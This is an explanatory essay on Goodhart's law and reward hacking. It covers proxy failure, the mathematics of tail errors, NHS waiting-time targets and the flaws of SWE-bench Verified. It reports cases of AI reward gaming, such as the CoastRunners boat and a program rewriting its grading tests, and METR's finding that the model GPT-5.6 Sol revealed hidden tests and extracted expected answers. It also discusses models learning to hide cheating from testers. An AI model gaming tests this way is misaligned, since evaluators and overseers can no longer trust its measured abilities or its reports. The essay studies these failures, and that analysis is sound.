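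Unlike "cheat" or "stumble", the verb "Goodhart" doesn't indicate whether the subject acted on purpose. The writer in the story about the snaps did not decide to chase them, and says that her "brain" was Goodharting, as if to distance herself from it. A teacher who corrects the children's answer sheets does so knowingly. Yudkowsky used "neutrally" to guard against reading that kind of intent into an AI's behaviour, but the verb alone doesn't rule it out. Showing that a system understood what its designers wanted and ignored it would require further evidence, such as the system having described the intended task correctly before it took the shortcut.

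The verb is useful because it can describe an event at a particular time. A system can start Goodharting halfway through its training and stop when engineers change the reward. Synthesis AI writes about models that "shift to goodharting" as they become more capable. Engineers can look for this shift, but they can recognise it only if they can judge whether the goal is being met without relying on the proxy. In the robot's case, they would also have to decide whether it had failed to serve their goal or had done the best it could with what they told it.

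## What AI researchers mean by Goodharting

One well-known case involves a video game, where anyone could see whether the system was serving its designers' goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more of a numerical reward. DeepMind (2020) later gave the intended goal as finishing the race as quickly as possible. However, the program earned its reward by hitting green blocks along the course.

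According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, the program learned to steer the boat into a sheltered lagoon and circle there, repeatedly hitting three targets. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored more points than it could have by completing the course normally.

DeepMind explains that the blocks were a "shaping reward", an extra reward that guides a program toward its final task. Shaping rewards make learning easier, but they can also change which strategy earns the most. Here circling earned the most, so further training on the same reward would only have made the boat better at circling.

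### Two senses, neither with a target

The boat was Goodharting in the narrow sense, since it exploited a proxy without serving the goal. The broad sense covers any loss from optimising a proxy. Suppose a company gives applicants a programming test and hires the one with the highest score. She earned her score honestly and is very good, but another applicant, who had a bad day, would have been better. This is Goodharting only in the broad sense, because the company lost something by relying on the test but nobody exploited it.

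Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the idea so broadly that every AI system meets the conditions for Goodharting. They point out that training never produces a model that fully achieves its stated objective, because the model cannot represent every possible solution, the training data are only a finite sample, and the search stops before it finds the best answer. The stated objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. In their account, strong optimisation can turn both errors from limited data and errors in the objective into a Goodhart failure.

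Karwowski and colleagues define "Goodharting" differently. They use it for cases where optimising a proxy improves performance on the true objective at first but, past some point, makes it worse. They consider it one type of reward gaming, where an agent finds an unintended way to increase its reward. By this definition, the boat Goodharted only if its racing improved for a while before it discovered the lagoon.

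None of these usages requires a numerical target. The program was supposed to get as many points as it could, without stopping at a particular number. If OpenAI had also set a target of, say, 10,000 points, the boat might have exploited the score by circling the lagoon and still missed the target, collecting only 8,000. Another boat might have passed 10,000 by racing properly, meeting the target without Goodharting.

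### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of Goodhart effect. These all fall under the broad sense of "Goodharting", and only one requires an agent that exploits the measure. A basketball team that judges players by height can suffer from all four.

| Kind | What happens to the team | Does the link between height and skill change? | Is there an exploiting agent? |
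|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It signs the tallest applicants, who are good but not the best | No | No |
| Extremal | It signs someone as tall as Robert Wadlow, who at 2.72 metres needed leg braces to walk | It is different at extreme heights, but nobody changed it | No |
| Causal | It gives its players thick-soled shoes to make them taller | Yes, because of what the team did | No |
| Adversarial | Applicants lie about their height | Yes, because of what the applicants did | Yes |

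The regressional and extremal kinds can occur when someone only selects among options. In the regressional kind, the proxy is an imperfect guide, so selecting for it also selects for luck. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between the two kinds to the difference between interpolation (predicting within the range of the data) and extrapolation (predicting beyond it).

An invented example shows how badly extrapolation can go. Suppose that *h* hours of extra practice a week add *h* − *h*²/20 units of learning, and that a school has only tried up to two hours. In that range, a straight line of 0.9 units per hour fits almost perfectly. A timetable program that relies on the line will recommend as many hours as possible. For 20 hours, the line predicts 18 units, but the pupils gain nothing. The best choice is ten hours, which adds five units.

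In that example, the same formula holds throughout, and the school's line was too simple. In other cases, the relationship changes at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low above it. Above that limit, measured wind speed has a different relationship to storm damage, however accurate the old data were.

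The causal kind requires an intervention. Someone might use a good model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even if the builder understood the original relationship perfectly. This kind is the closest of the four to Goodhart's formulation.

The adversarial kind includes the credit applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, who inflate their figures in response to a published formula. It also includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An adversary can also exploit a measure when no bounty is offered. Suppose a lobbyist knows that a ministry chooses road projects by their traffic forecasts. He puts forward only projects that would make money for his client and whose forecasts are too high. The client's profit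 may be unrelated to forecast errors across all possible projects, but the two will tend to be correlated among the projects the ministry chooses.

The same act can belong to different kinds of Goodharting depending on whose goal is at stake. When a teacher alters her pupils' marks, Manheim and Garrabrant class it as causal if she is using the marks to promote learning and as adversarial if an education authority is using them to judge her, though the marks are equally useless in both cases.

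### A score of 4 and an expected value of 2

The regressional kind, which includes Garrabrant's bell-curve example, differs most from Goodhart's formulation. Let a candidate's score be *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is how well the candidate meets the goal and *E* is an error independent of *G*. Both follow a bell curve (normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1.

On average, *G* and *E* each account for half of the score, so a candidate who scores 4 has an expected value of 2. The general formula for a score of *m* is

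expected *G* = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)),

which here gives *m*/2. A more accurate test, with an error variance of 0.25, would raise the expected value of a candidate who scores 4 to 3.2. With the original test, about two-thirds of the candidates who score 4 have a true value between 1.3 and 2.7.

Nobody has cheated, and the same rule holds for low and high scores. An employer who had worked out this rule from past candidates, before using the test to hire anyone, would correctly predict a value of 2 for the candidate who scored 4. The regularity has not collapsed, so Goodhart's formulation does not apply. An employer who took the score at face value would be disappointed and may also have missed someone better, but those losses are Goodharting only in the broad sense.

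Even among candidates who score at least 4, about one in 430, an extra point on the score still adds half a point of value on average. The relationship can look as if it has collapsed because the correlation between score and value is only 0.27 in this group, compared with 0.71 across all candidates. The correlation is lower because the group's scores are close together, so differences in score account for little of the variation in true value. A coach who measures only players over two metres tall may likewise find that height is a poor guide to skill.

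Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, because any inexact proxy diverges from the goal at the top of the scale. Demski and Garrabrant think it is the easiest of the four to overcome by correcting for known errors. In this example, the employer would halve every score. Halving makes the employer's expectations accurate but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the one who scored 4 is still a better choice than those who scored lower.

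### When more optimisation is useless or harmful

In the normal case, choosing a higher score always helps, although each extra point is worth only half of what it seems. The results are much worse with other kinds of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They start from the proverb about measures and targets but analyse optimisation, examining what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the options in the top share *α* of scores and *α* becomes smaller.

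They show that the result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the true value of every option lies between 0 and 1, and someone keeps only those that score at least 4. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, while an option worth nothing needs an error of at least 4. Fewer of the worthless options will pass, but the result also depends on how far those that do pass exceed the threshold.

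| How the errors are distributed | Average score of passing options worth 1 | Average score of passing options worth 0 | Effect of raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with variance 1 | 4.28 | 4.23 | Still helps |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Power law, with density falling as the fifth power | 5 | 5.33 | Does harm |

Normal errors become rare so fast that errors above 4 exceed 4 by less, on average, than errors above 3 exceed 3. With exponential errors, the average excess is the same at every level. With this power law, the average excess is a third of the level, so it is 1 for errors above 3 and 1.33 for errors above 4. The worthless options that pass therefore have higher scores on average than the good ones, and raising the threshold removes good options faster than worthless ones.

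El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example with power-law errors in which the proxy's overall correlation with the goal is above 0.9999. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the chosen options first rises, then falls sharply to the value of a random choice.

They offer a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when such errors are possible. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, keeping less than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if goal and error are both normally distributed, their limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one option in fifty billion. Two proxies can therefore have the same correlation with the goal and very different safe limits. If extreme values of the goal are much more common than extreme errors, the proxy instead becomes a better guide at the top of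 the scale.

If the errors are independent of the goal, the options that pass a given threshold are on average at least as good as a random choice, because a better option always needs a smaller error in its favour to pass. This holds even when optimisation is harmful in the sense of giving a worse result than stopping earlier. Optimisation can do worse than a random choice only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case, in which the largest errors occur among the worst options. Stricter selection then lowers the expected value of the goal without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

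### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them changes the size of the effect but not its nature. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. If they are independent, about 80 per cent of a very high score reflects true value. If they tend to rise together, with a covariance of 1, this falls to about 71 per cent, because the error accounts for more of the score. With a covariance of −1, the expected true value equals the score.

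In all these cases, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options approaches zero, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. The candidate who scored 4 is a borderline example, with equal variances. The name "Goodhart's law" therefore now covers a situation in which stricter selection always helps.

The other example has a much worse result. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error is likely to be very large when the goal is close to zero. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields mainly options with large errors and almost no value. For a threshold of *m*, the expected value of the goal is roughly (*η*/*m*)^(*b*−1), where *η* is the smallest possible error and a larger *b* makes large errors rarer. If *η* is 1 and the threshold is 100, the selected options have an average value of about 0.0001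 when *b* is 3, and 0.000001 when *b* is 4.

In this construction, the goal suffers more when large errors are rarer, because an error of a given size then implies an even lower value of the goal. With independent errors, heavier tails made over-optimisation worse. So if the error depends on the goal, knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to predict the harm from over-optimisation. The example proves only that this can happen, since Majka and El-Mhamdi chose the dependence themselves. They suggest studying how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice.

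The definitions of "strong" and "weak" also changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options, while the formal definition of 2025 requires the goal to fall to its minimum. The power-law example in which selection ends up no better than a random choice is therefore strong by the older definition but only weak by the newer one.

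Maier and colleagues use this mathematics to argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They think the strong form is plausibly the default, since nobody can characterise the gap between proxy and goal or know in advance where the breaking point is. The theorems alone don't support this, because not knowing whether an error has a heavy tail is no evidence that it does. Their case depends more on the stakes, since they expect the failure to be an irreversible loss of control over AI.

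El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case where the dependence comes from feedback. An algorithm recommends content to a user over 100 rounds, with each item represented by a number. The user's own taste is 0.2, but it drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The goal is the user's satisfaction when taste drifts easily. The proxy is that satisfaction calculated as if taste were ten times more firmly fixed than it is.

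El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed only in how far each moved its recommendations after a response. The proxy and the goal had a high correlation, 0.8, across all versions. But the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version on the goal scored 56,539. Choosing by the proxy delivered less than 2 per cent of the satisfaction available. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

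### Two definitions of reward hacking

The tail results concern the selection of options from a distribution. Researchers who study reinforcement learning have also tried to define when a reward invites the kind of behaviour seen in the boat. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward across policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the expected proxy reward of policy *π* and *J*₂(*π*) its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π′* for which

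*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π′*) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π′*).

In other words, switching from *π* to *π′* can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because cleaning one more counted room always makes up for leaving out the kitchen.

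That is true only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose it can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic if it lands heads and doing nothing otherwise. This policy's expected proxy reward and expected true reward are both 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

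Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly always so. If a robot may randomise freely, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. In every other case, some small change in how often the robot takes each action will raise one expected reward and lower the other, because expected reward is linear in these frequencies. If only a finite number of policies are possible, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

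Under this definition, a pair can be hackable even if no system ever hacks it. Skalse and colleagues chose this cautious standard because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will reach, and they acknowledge that it weakens their practical conclusions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models and related systems, attributes to them a definition in which optimising the proxy "strictly decreases" true performance. Their definition requires only that two policies exist such that switching from one to the other would improve the proxy score and reduce true performance.

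*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that a useful definition of reward hacking should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. It would be odd to call it reward hacking when a system trained on the exact opposite of the true reward gets terrible results. The paper also argues for a threshold, so that a mediocre result does not count as a hack merely because a better one was possible.

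Both are defined relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before optimisation. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commuting times because the two correlate when people drive normally. A proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

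Suppose the robot's base policy is to clean each room with a probability of one half, which earns 1.5 points of true reward on average. If the robot is then trained on a proxy reward that counts only the attic, it may learn to clean only the attic, which earns 1 point. This is a hack by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot earns at least 2 points, so this is not a hack. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the same pair of true reward and proxy was hackable once the robot could act randomly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Laidlaw and colleagues' definition the less strict of the two and uses it to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable.

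The base policy also brings the idea closer to Goodhart's formulation. The correlation under ordinary behaviour is a statistical regularity, and optimisation leads to behaviour where it no longer holds. In CoastRunners, ordinary players might well score more points the further they get around the course, but that relationship need not hold for a boat that stays in the lagoon.

### Specification gaming and overfitting

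Specification gaming, or following instructions too literally, is close to the narrow sense of Goodharting. It does not require reinforcement learning. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that was supposed to produce its own oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, reward gaming, reward tampering and several other terms as synonyms for reward hacking or as closely related to it. Some researchers reserve "tampering" for cases in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or a stored value. By that definition, the boat was gaming its reward, while a program that rewrites the tests used to grade it is arguably tampering. Skalse and colleagues think the distinction is imprecise, because a reward could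 in principle penalise every form of tampering.

Wang and colleagues include much milder behaviour under the same heading, such as a language model that writes longer answers because people rated long answers highly during training. The model has exploited the raters in the narrow sense only if the extra length impresses them without helping readers, and the length of the answers alone is not enough to tell whether that happened.

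Overfitting occurs when a model fits its training data so closely that it performs worse on new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat it as an instance of Goodhart's law, with accuracy on the training examples as the proxy and accuracy on future examples as the goal. Overfitting fits the broad sense of Goodharting well, but its proxy and goal are the same measure applied to different data, so developers can detect the problem by testing the model on examples they kept out of training.

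That check would not have caught the boat's behavior, because on a fresh run of the same game the boat would presumably have returned to the lagoon and scored just as highly. The score reliably measured points, but OpenAI wanted something else. Collecting more data, which can fix overfitting, does not correct a reward for the wrong thing.

### Experiments that measure proxy and goal separately

Researchers can measure how often optimising a proxy does harm only if they also know the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore built many small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew a true reward at random, then made ten proxies by mixing it in different proportions with another random reward. They trained agents on each proxy with gradually increasing optimisation pressure and recorded how much true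 reward the agents earned at each stage.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Karwowski and colleagues call Goodharting "pervasive" in a section heading, and common but not universal in their discussion of the result. The figure depends heavily on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems. It also counts only cases where the true reward fell, so it leaves out any agent whose true reward levelled off well below the best possible value, even though that agent would have Goodharted in the broad sense.

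They explain the falls geometrically. A walker who wants to go east might follow an instruction to go as far north-east as possible. At first this takes her east as well. Then she meets a long wall that runs north and slightly west. Walking along it still takes her further north-east overall, because her progress north outweighs her drift west, but she is now moving away from her goal. The limits on what an agent can do act like this wall. The true reward falls because the agent has run out of ways to improve the proxy that also help with the goal, not because either reward has changed or the agent has discovered a trick.

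Laidlaw and colleagues used more realistic simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and a language model trained on human feedback. In each setting, the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the base policy. When they optimised the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its starting level. Since they chose these settings to study reward hacking, the results show that their definition fits realistic cases but don't show how common such cases are. Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Pan and co-authors tested hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

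Laidlaw and colleagues also reduced the damage by penalising the system for straying too far from the base policy. Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, which compares how likely the old and new policies are to take each action. Laidlaw and colleagues found that comparing the situations each policy ends up in worked better. With this penalty, a system trained on the flawed proxy could still improve on the base policy by the true reward in all their settings. The strength needed depends on how closely the proxy follows the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation, but developers normally use a proxy because they can't score every action by the true reward.

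## Cases on which the three meanings disagree

Outside a simulation, nobody can look up how much a high score has harmed the real goal, so it is more practical to ask four narrower questions. Did a statistical relationship change? Did the measure become less informative? Did someone raise the measure without serving the goal? Did anyone set a target level, and did anyone meet it?

Goodhart's formulation predicts that a relationship will change. Strathern's requires both a target and a measure that has become less informative. Goodharting in the narrow sense requires someone to have improved the measured result without serving the goal.

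### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began publishing yearly ratings, from zero to three stars, for the trusts of England's National Health Service (NHS). A trust is a public body that runs, for example, a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Each rating drew on about 50 kinds of target but depended mostly on a few key ones. Chief executives whose trusts missed the key targets risked losing their jobs.

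*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared results on three key targets before and after the ratings began to apply, and found that reported performance had improved greatly.

| Key target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and emergency (A&E): see at least 90% of patients within four hours from March 2003, and 98% from January 2005 | 23% stayed longer in 2002 | 5.3% stayed longer in April to June 2004 |
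| Ambulances: reach at least 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | 1 of 17 trusts exceeded 75% in the year to March 2000 | 14 of 17 did in the year to March 2005 |
| Planned admissions: no wait above 18 months by March 2001, falling in steps to 9 months by March 2004 | 185,000 people had waited over 9 months in March 1998 | 41 had in March 2005 |

A target alone had much less effect. Wales had the same eight-minute target for ambulances, but its reported rate stayed at about 50 per cent from 2001 to 2004. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* treats the comparison as a natural experiment, because only England put its trusts' reputations at stake. The other countries of the United Kingdom assumed that trusts would improve once they knew how they compared with the target.

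Some English trusts improved their figures without improving care. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly as response time increases. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to bring them under the eight-minute limit. Trusts also classed between under 10 and over 50 per cent of their emergency calls as life-threatening, so their figures were hardly comparable.

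In A&E, doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Inspectors also found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, which helped to meet a separate 12-hour limit on finding a bed for each emergency admission.

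The worst harm came from a target that a hospital met with accurate figures. Eye specialists in Bristol shortened waits for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their sight over two years as a result. New patients did see a doctor sooner, so an auditor who checked only the records for new appointments would have found nothing wrong. Planned operations had a similar problem. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, hospitals treated the people who had waited longest before others in more urgent need, while their overall activity hardly rose.

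Bevan and Hood point out that when a target is met, all may be well, unmeasured care may have got worse, staff may have met the target without achieving its purpose, or the figures may be false. They could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. Hood and Piotrowska describe the same difficulty for public spending figures. Once people have a reason to misreport, any change in a figure mixes a real change with a change in reporting, so figures from before and after that point are no longer comparable.

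Patient surveys and audits provide partial checks on the official figures. In surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in A&E rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 per cent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but their answers suggest that waits did improve, though by less than the official figures implied. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of the 41 trusts it checked in 2002. After later checks at 55 trusts, it concluded that the errors were too small to make the national trends unreliable.

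Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts and found dramatic improvements in A&E waits between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted. This conflicts less with the inspectors' findings than it seems to, because a statistical search across every trust can miss tricks that only a few use, and a collection of incidents doesn't show how common they are.

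Better evidence on whether patients benefited came from a later period. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined 24.7 million A&E visits between April 2011 and March 2013, by which time the required share was 95 per cent. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three authors worked, reports that more than one patient in ten left in the ten minutes before the limit. Data from a large American hospital had no such spike.

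Gruber and his co-authors had no records from before the target, so they estimated what would have happened without it. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times well away from the four-hour limit and extended it through the times near the limit. Compared with this curve, patients affected by the target left 21 minutes sooner on average. Relabelling explains little of the spike. Invented times should make some final digits unusually common, and by that test under 1 per cent of the records looked false.

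The target distorted medical decisions. Admissions rose by about 12 per cent among the affected patients, and many of those admitted then received little treatment, apparently because admission counted as the end of the wait. Yet the number of affected patients who died within 30 days fell by 14 per cent. The gain was smaller a year after the visit, when 8.7 per cent had died instead of 9 per cent. Shorter waits seem to be the reason, rather than the extra admissions. The gains varied with how ill patients were, which affected how much their waits fell, but not with ward crowding, which affected how many people the hospital admitted. They were largest for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where delay is dangerous, and absent for several cancers.

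This result assumes that doctors did not pick out the patients with better prospects and hurry them through. Gruber and colleagues tested this assumption using characteristics that treatment cannot change, such as age, and found little difference between the patients who moved ahead of the limit and the rest. The estimate also compares keeping the target with suddenly removing it in hospitals that keep the same staff and computers, so it can't confirm the improvements reported before 2005. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites an earlier review that found the target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes.

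Some relationships therefore changed. Admission just before the four-hour limit became a poorer sign that a patient needed much hospital treatment, and some recorded ambulance times near eight minutes no longer matched the real ones. But long waits still went with worse outcomes. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million patients in England that found about one extra death within 30 days for every 82 people admitted after a delay of six to eight hours. The official four-hour figure also remained somewhat informative. In December 2019 it showed that hospitals had dealt with only 79.8 per cent of A&E patients within four hours, the worst result on record. If staff could have produced any number they liked, the figure would presumably have stayed near 95 per cent.

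### GPT-5.6 Sol and the length of a task

METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran into a much more direct problem when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person, not the time the system spends on it.

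METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, but notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a system cheats.

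| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how the same set of runs can produce such different answers. Suppose a system attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves six honestly, fails four and cheats on ten. If cheating counts as failure, the system succeeds on 30 per cent of the tasks, so its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is above 20 hours. Leaving out the ten cheating attempts gives six successes out of ten, or 60 per cent, from half as much data. METR would like to know how many of those ten tasks the system could have solved honestly,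 but none of the three methods can measure that.

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, where it needed data most. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

The damage extends to people who have no particular interest in Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would overtake both. Anthropic's models didn't cause this uncertainty, but a customer can't use the scores to choose between them and Sol. Anyone comparing systems must now also trust the tester to have caught every cheat by every system. A system that hides its cheating well will score higher than an equally capable one that cheats openly.

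To judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared for its own model. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review did not change any of its conclusions.

The rate of detected cheating is itself an ambiguous measure, because a fall could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, since a company that notices this would probably notice worse misbehavior. METR would be more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

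Here Goodharting in the narrow sense left METR unable to report the time horizon with confidence. The time horizon relies on a link between passing tasks and ability, and Sol broke that link by passing tasks without doing the work. Each task had its own pass mark, but nobody had told Sol or OpenAI to reach a particular time horizon, so Strathern's condition was not met.

### SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also go wrong without any system gaming it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, a system receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers repaired it. It must write a repair without seeing the tests used to judge it. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

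OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those they thought unfair. Developers soon reported their scores on it with almost every major release. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the systems or the problems explained the small gain. It stopped using the benchmark in February and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

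Part of the trouble was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair need not have. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, and so rejected repairs that worked. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked work that the description left out. For example, the programmers on one project had repaired three faults at once, and the benchmark described one of them but tested for all three.

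These faults lower scores. A system that solved every problem in the set except the 82 would score 83.6 per cent, not far above the best result at the time. The faults mattered little when systems were also failing hundreds of sound problems, but they made up much of what was left to solve once scores neared the top of the scale.

Models score higher when they have already seen the answers. The projects are public, and companies train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds on each problem to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some descriptions or repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to recall the fault and the exact change that fixed it. GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs while it asked questions, so OpenAI used another model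 to check that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

OpenAI also found that models did better on problems they had seen, although remembering an answer doesn't prove that a model used it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not ask for, and the software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had improved over the previous six months. The effect of exposure was therefore large enough to matter, but this doesn't show that exposure caused the improvement.

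Deliberate exploitation would be different. Examples are a system that extracts the hidden tests, as Sol did, or a company that trains on the answers in order to score well. OpenAI reports neither. A model can gain undeserved marks because it happened to see a benchmark problem in training, or lose marks because a correct answer is marked wrong, without anyone exploiting the benchmark. An overall score does not separate these gains and losses, which may partly cancel out.

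In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) group contamination, flawed tests and strategic optimisation under Goodhart's law. They also cite the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models scored about 23 per cent at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that some of the gap exists because the newer problems are harder.

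The faulty tests don't fit any version of the law well. A test that rejected correct repairs in 2026 had already rejected them in 2024, before developers took notice of the benchmark, so it had not collapsed or ceased to be good. Exposure fits better, since it weakened the link between the score and programming ability after the problems became public. The benchmark as a whole had become less informative, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed". But companies could have weakened the benchmark without considering it, by training on as much public code as possible to make their models better at programming. Nobody had set a required score either, although developers preferred a high one.

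### The answers compared

Four earlier cases show combinations that these three do not. The M3 equations failed before Britain had a public money target, and the companies that increased M3 were not trying to do so. In the degree example, better teaching raised nine out of ten students above the mark for a 2.1, which made the grade less useful to employers. The CoastRunners boat collected points by circling a lagoon instead of finishing the race. The job candidate who scored 4 had an expected value of 2, the value that past data would have predicted.

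| Case | Did a relationship change? | Did the measure become less informative? | Did someone raise it without serving the goal? | Target set, and met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English waiting times | Some did, but long waits still went with more deaths | Yes near the limits; national trends stayed usable | Yes, at some trusts | Set; mostly met in 2011–13, missed by 2019 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, between passing tasks and being able to do them | Yes | Yes | None for the time horizon |
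| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, between the score and programming ability | Yes, especially among the best systems | Exposure raised it; no deliberate exploitation reported | None |
| M3 equations | Yes | Yes as a guide to spending; disputed for inflation | No | No public target at the time |
| Better teaching and the 2.1 | No | Yes, for telling students apart | No | Set at 60; nine in ten met it |
| CoastRunners | Probably, though nobody measured it | Yes, as a guide to how that boat raced | Yes | None |
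| Candidate who scored 4 | No | No | No | None |

### Which meanings imply one another

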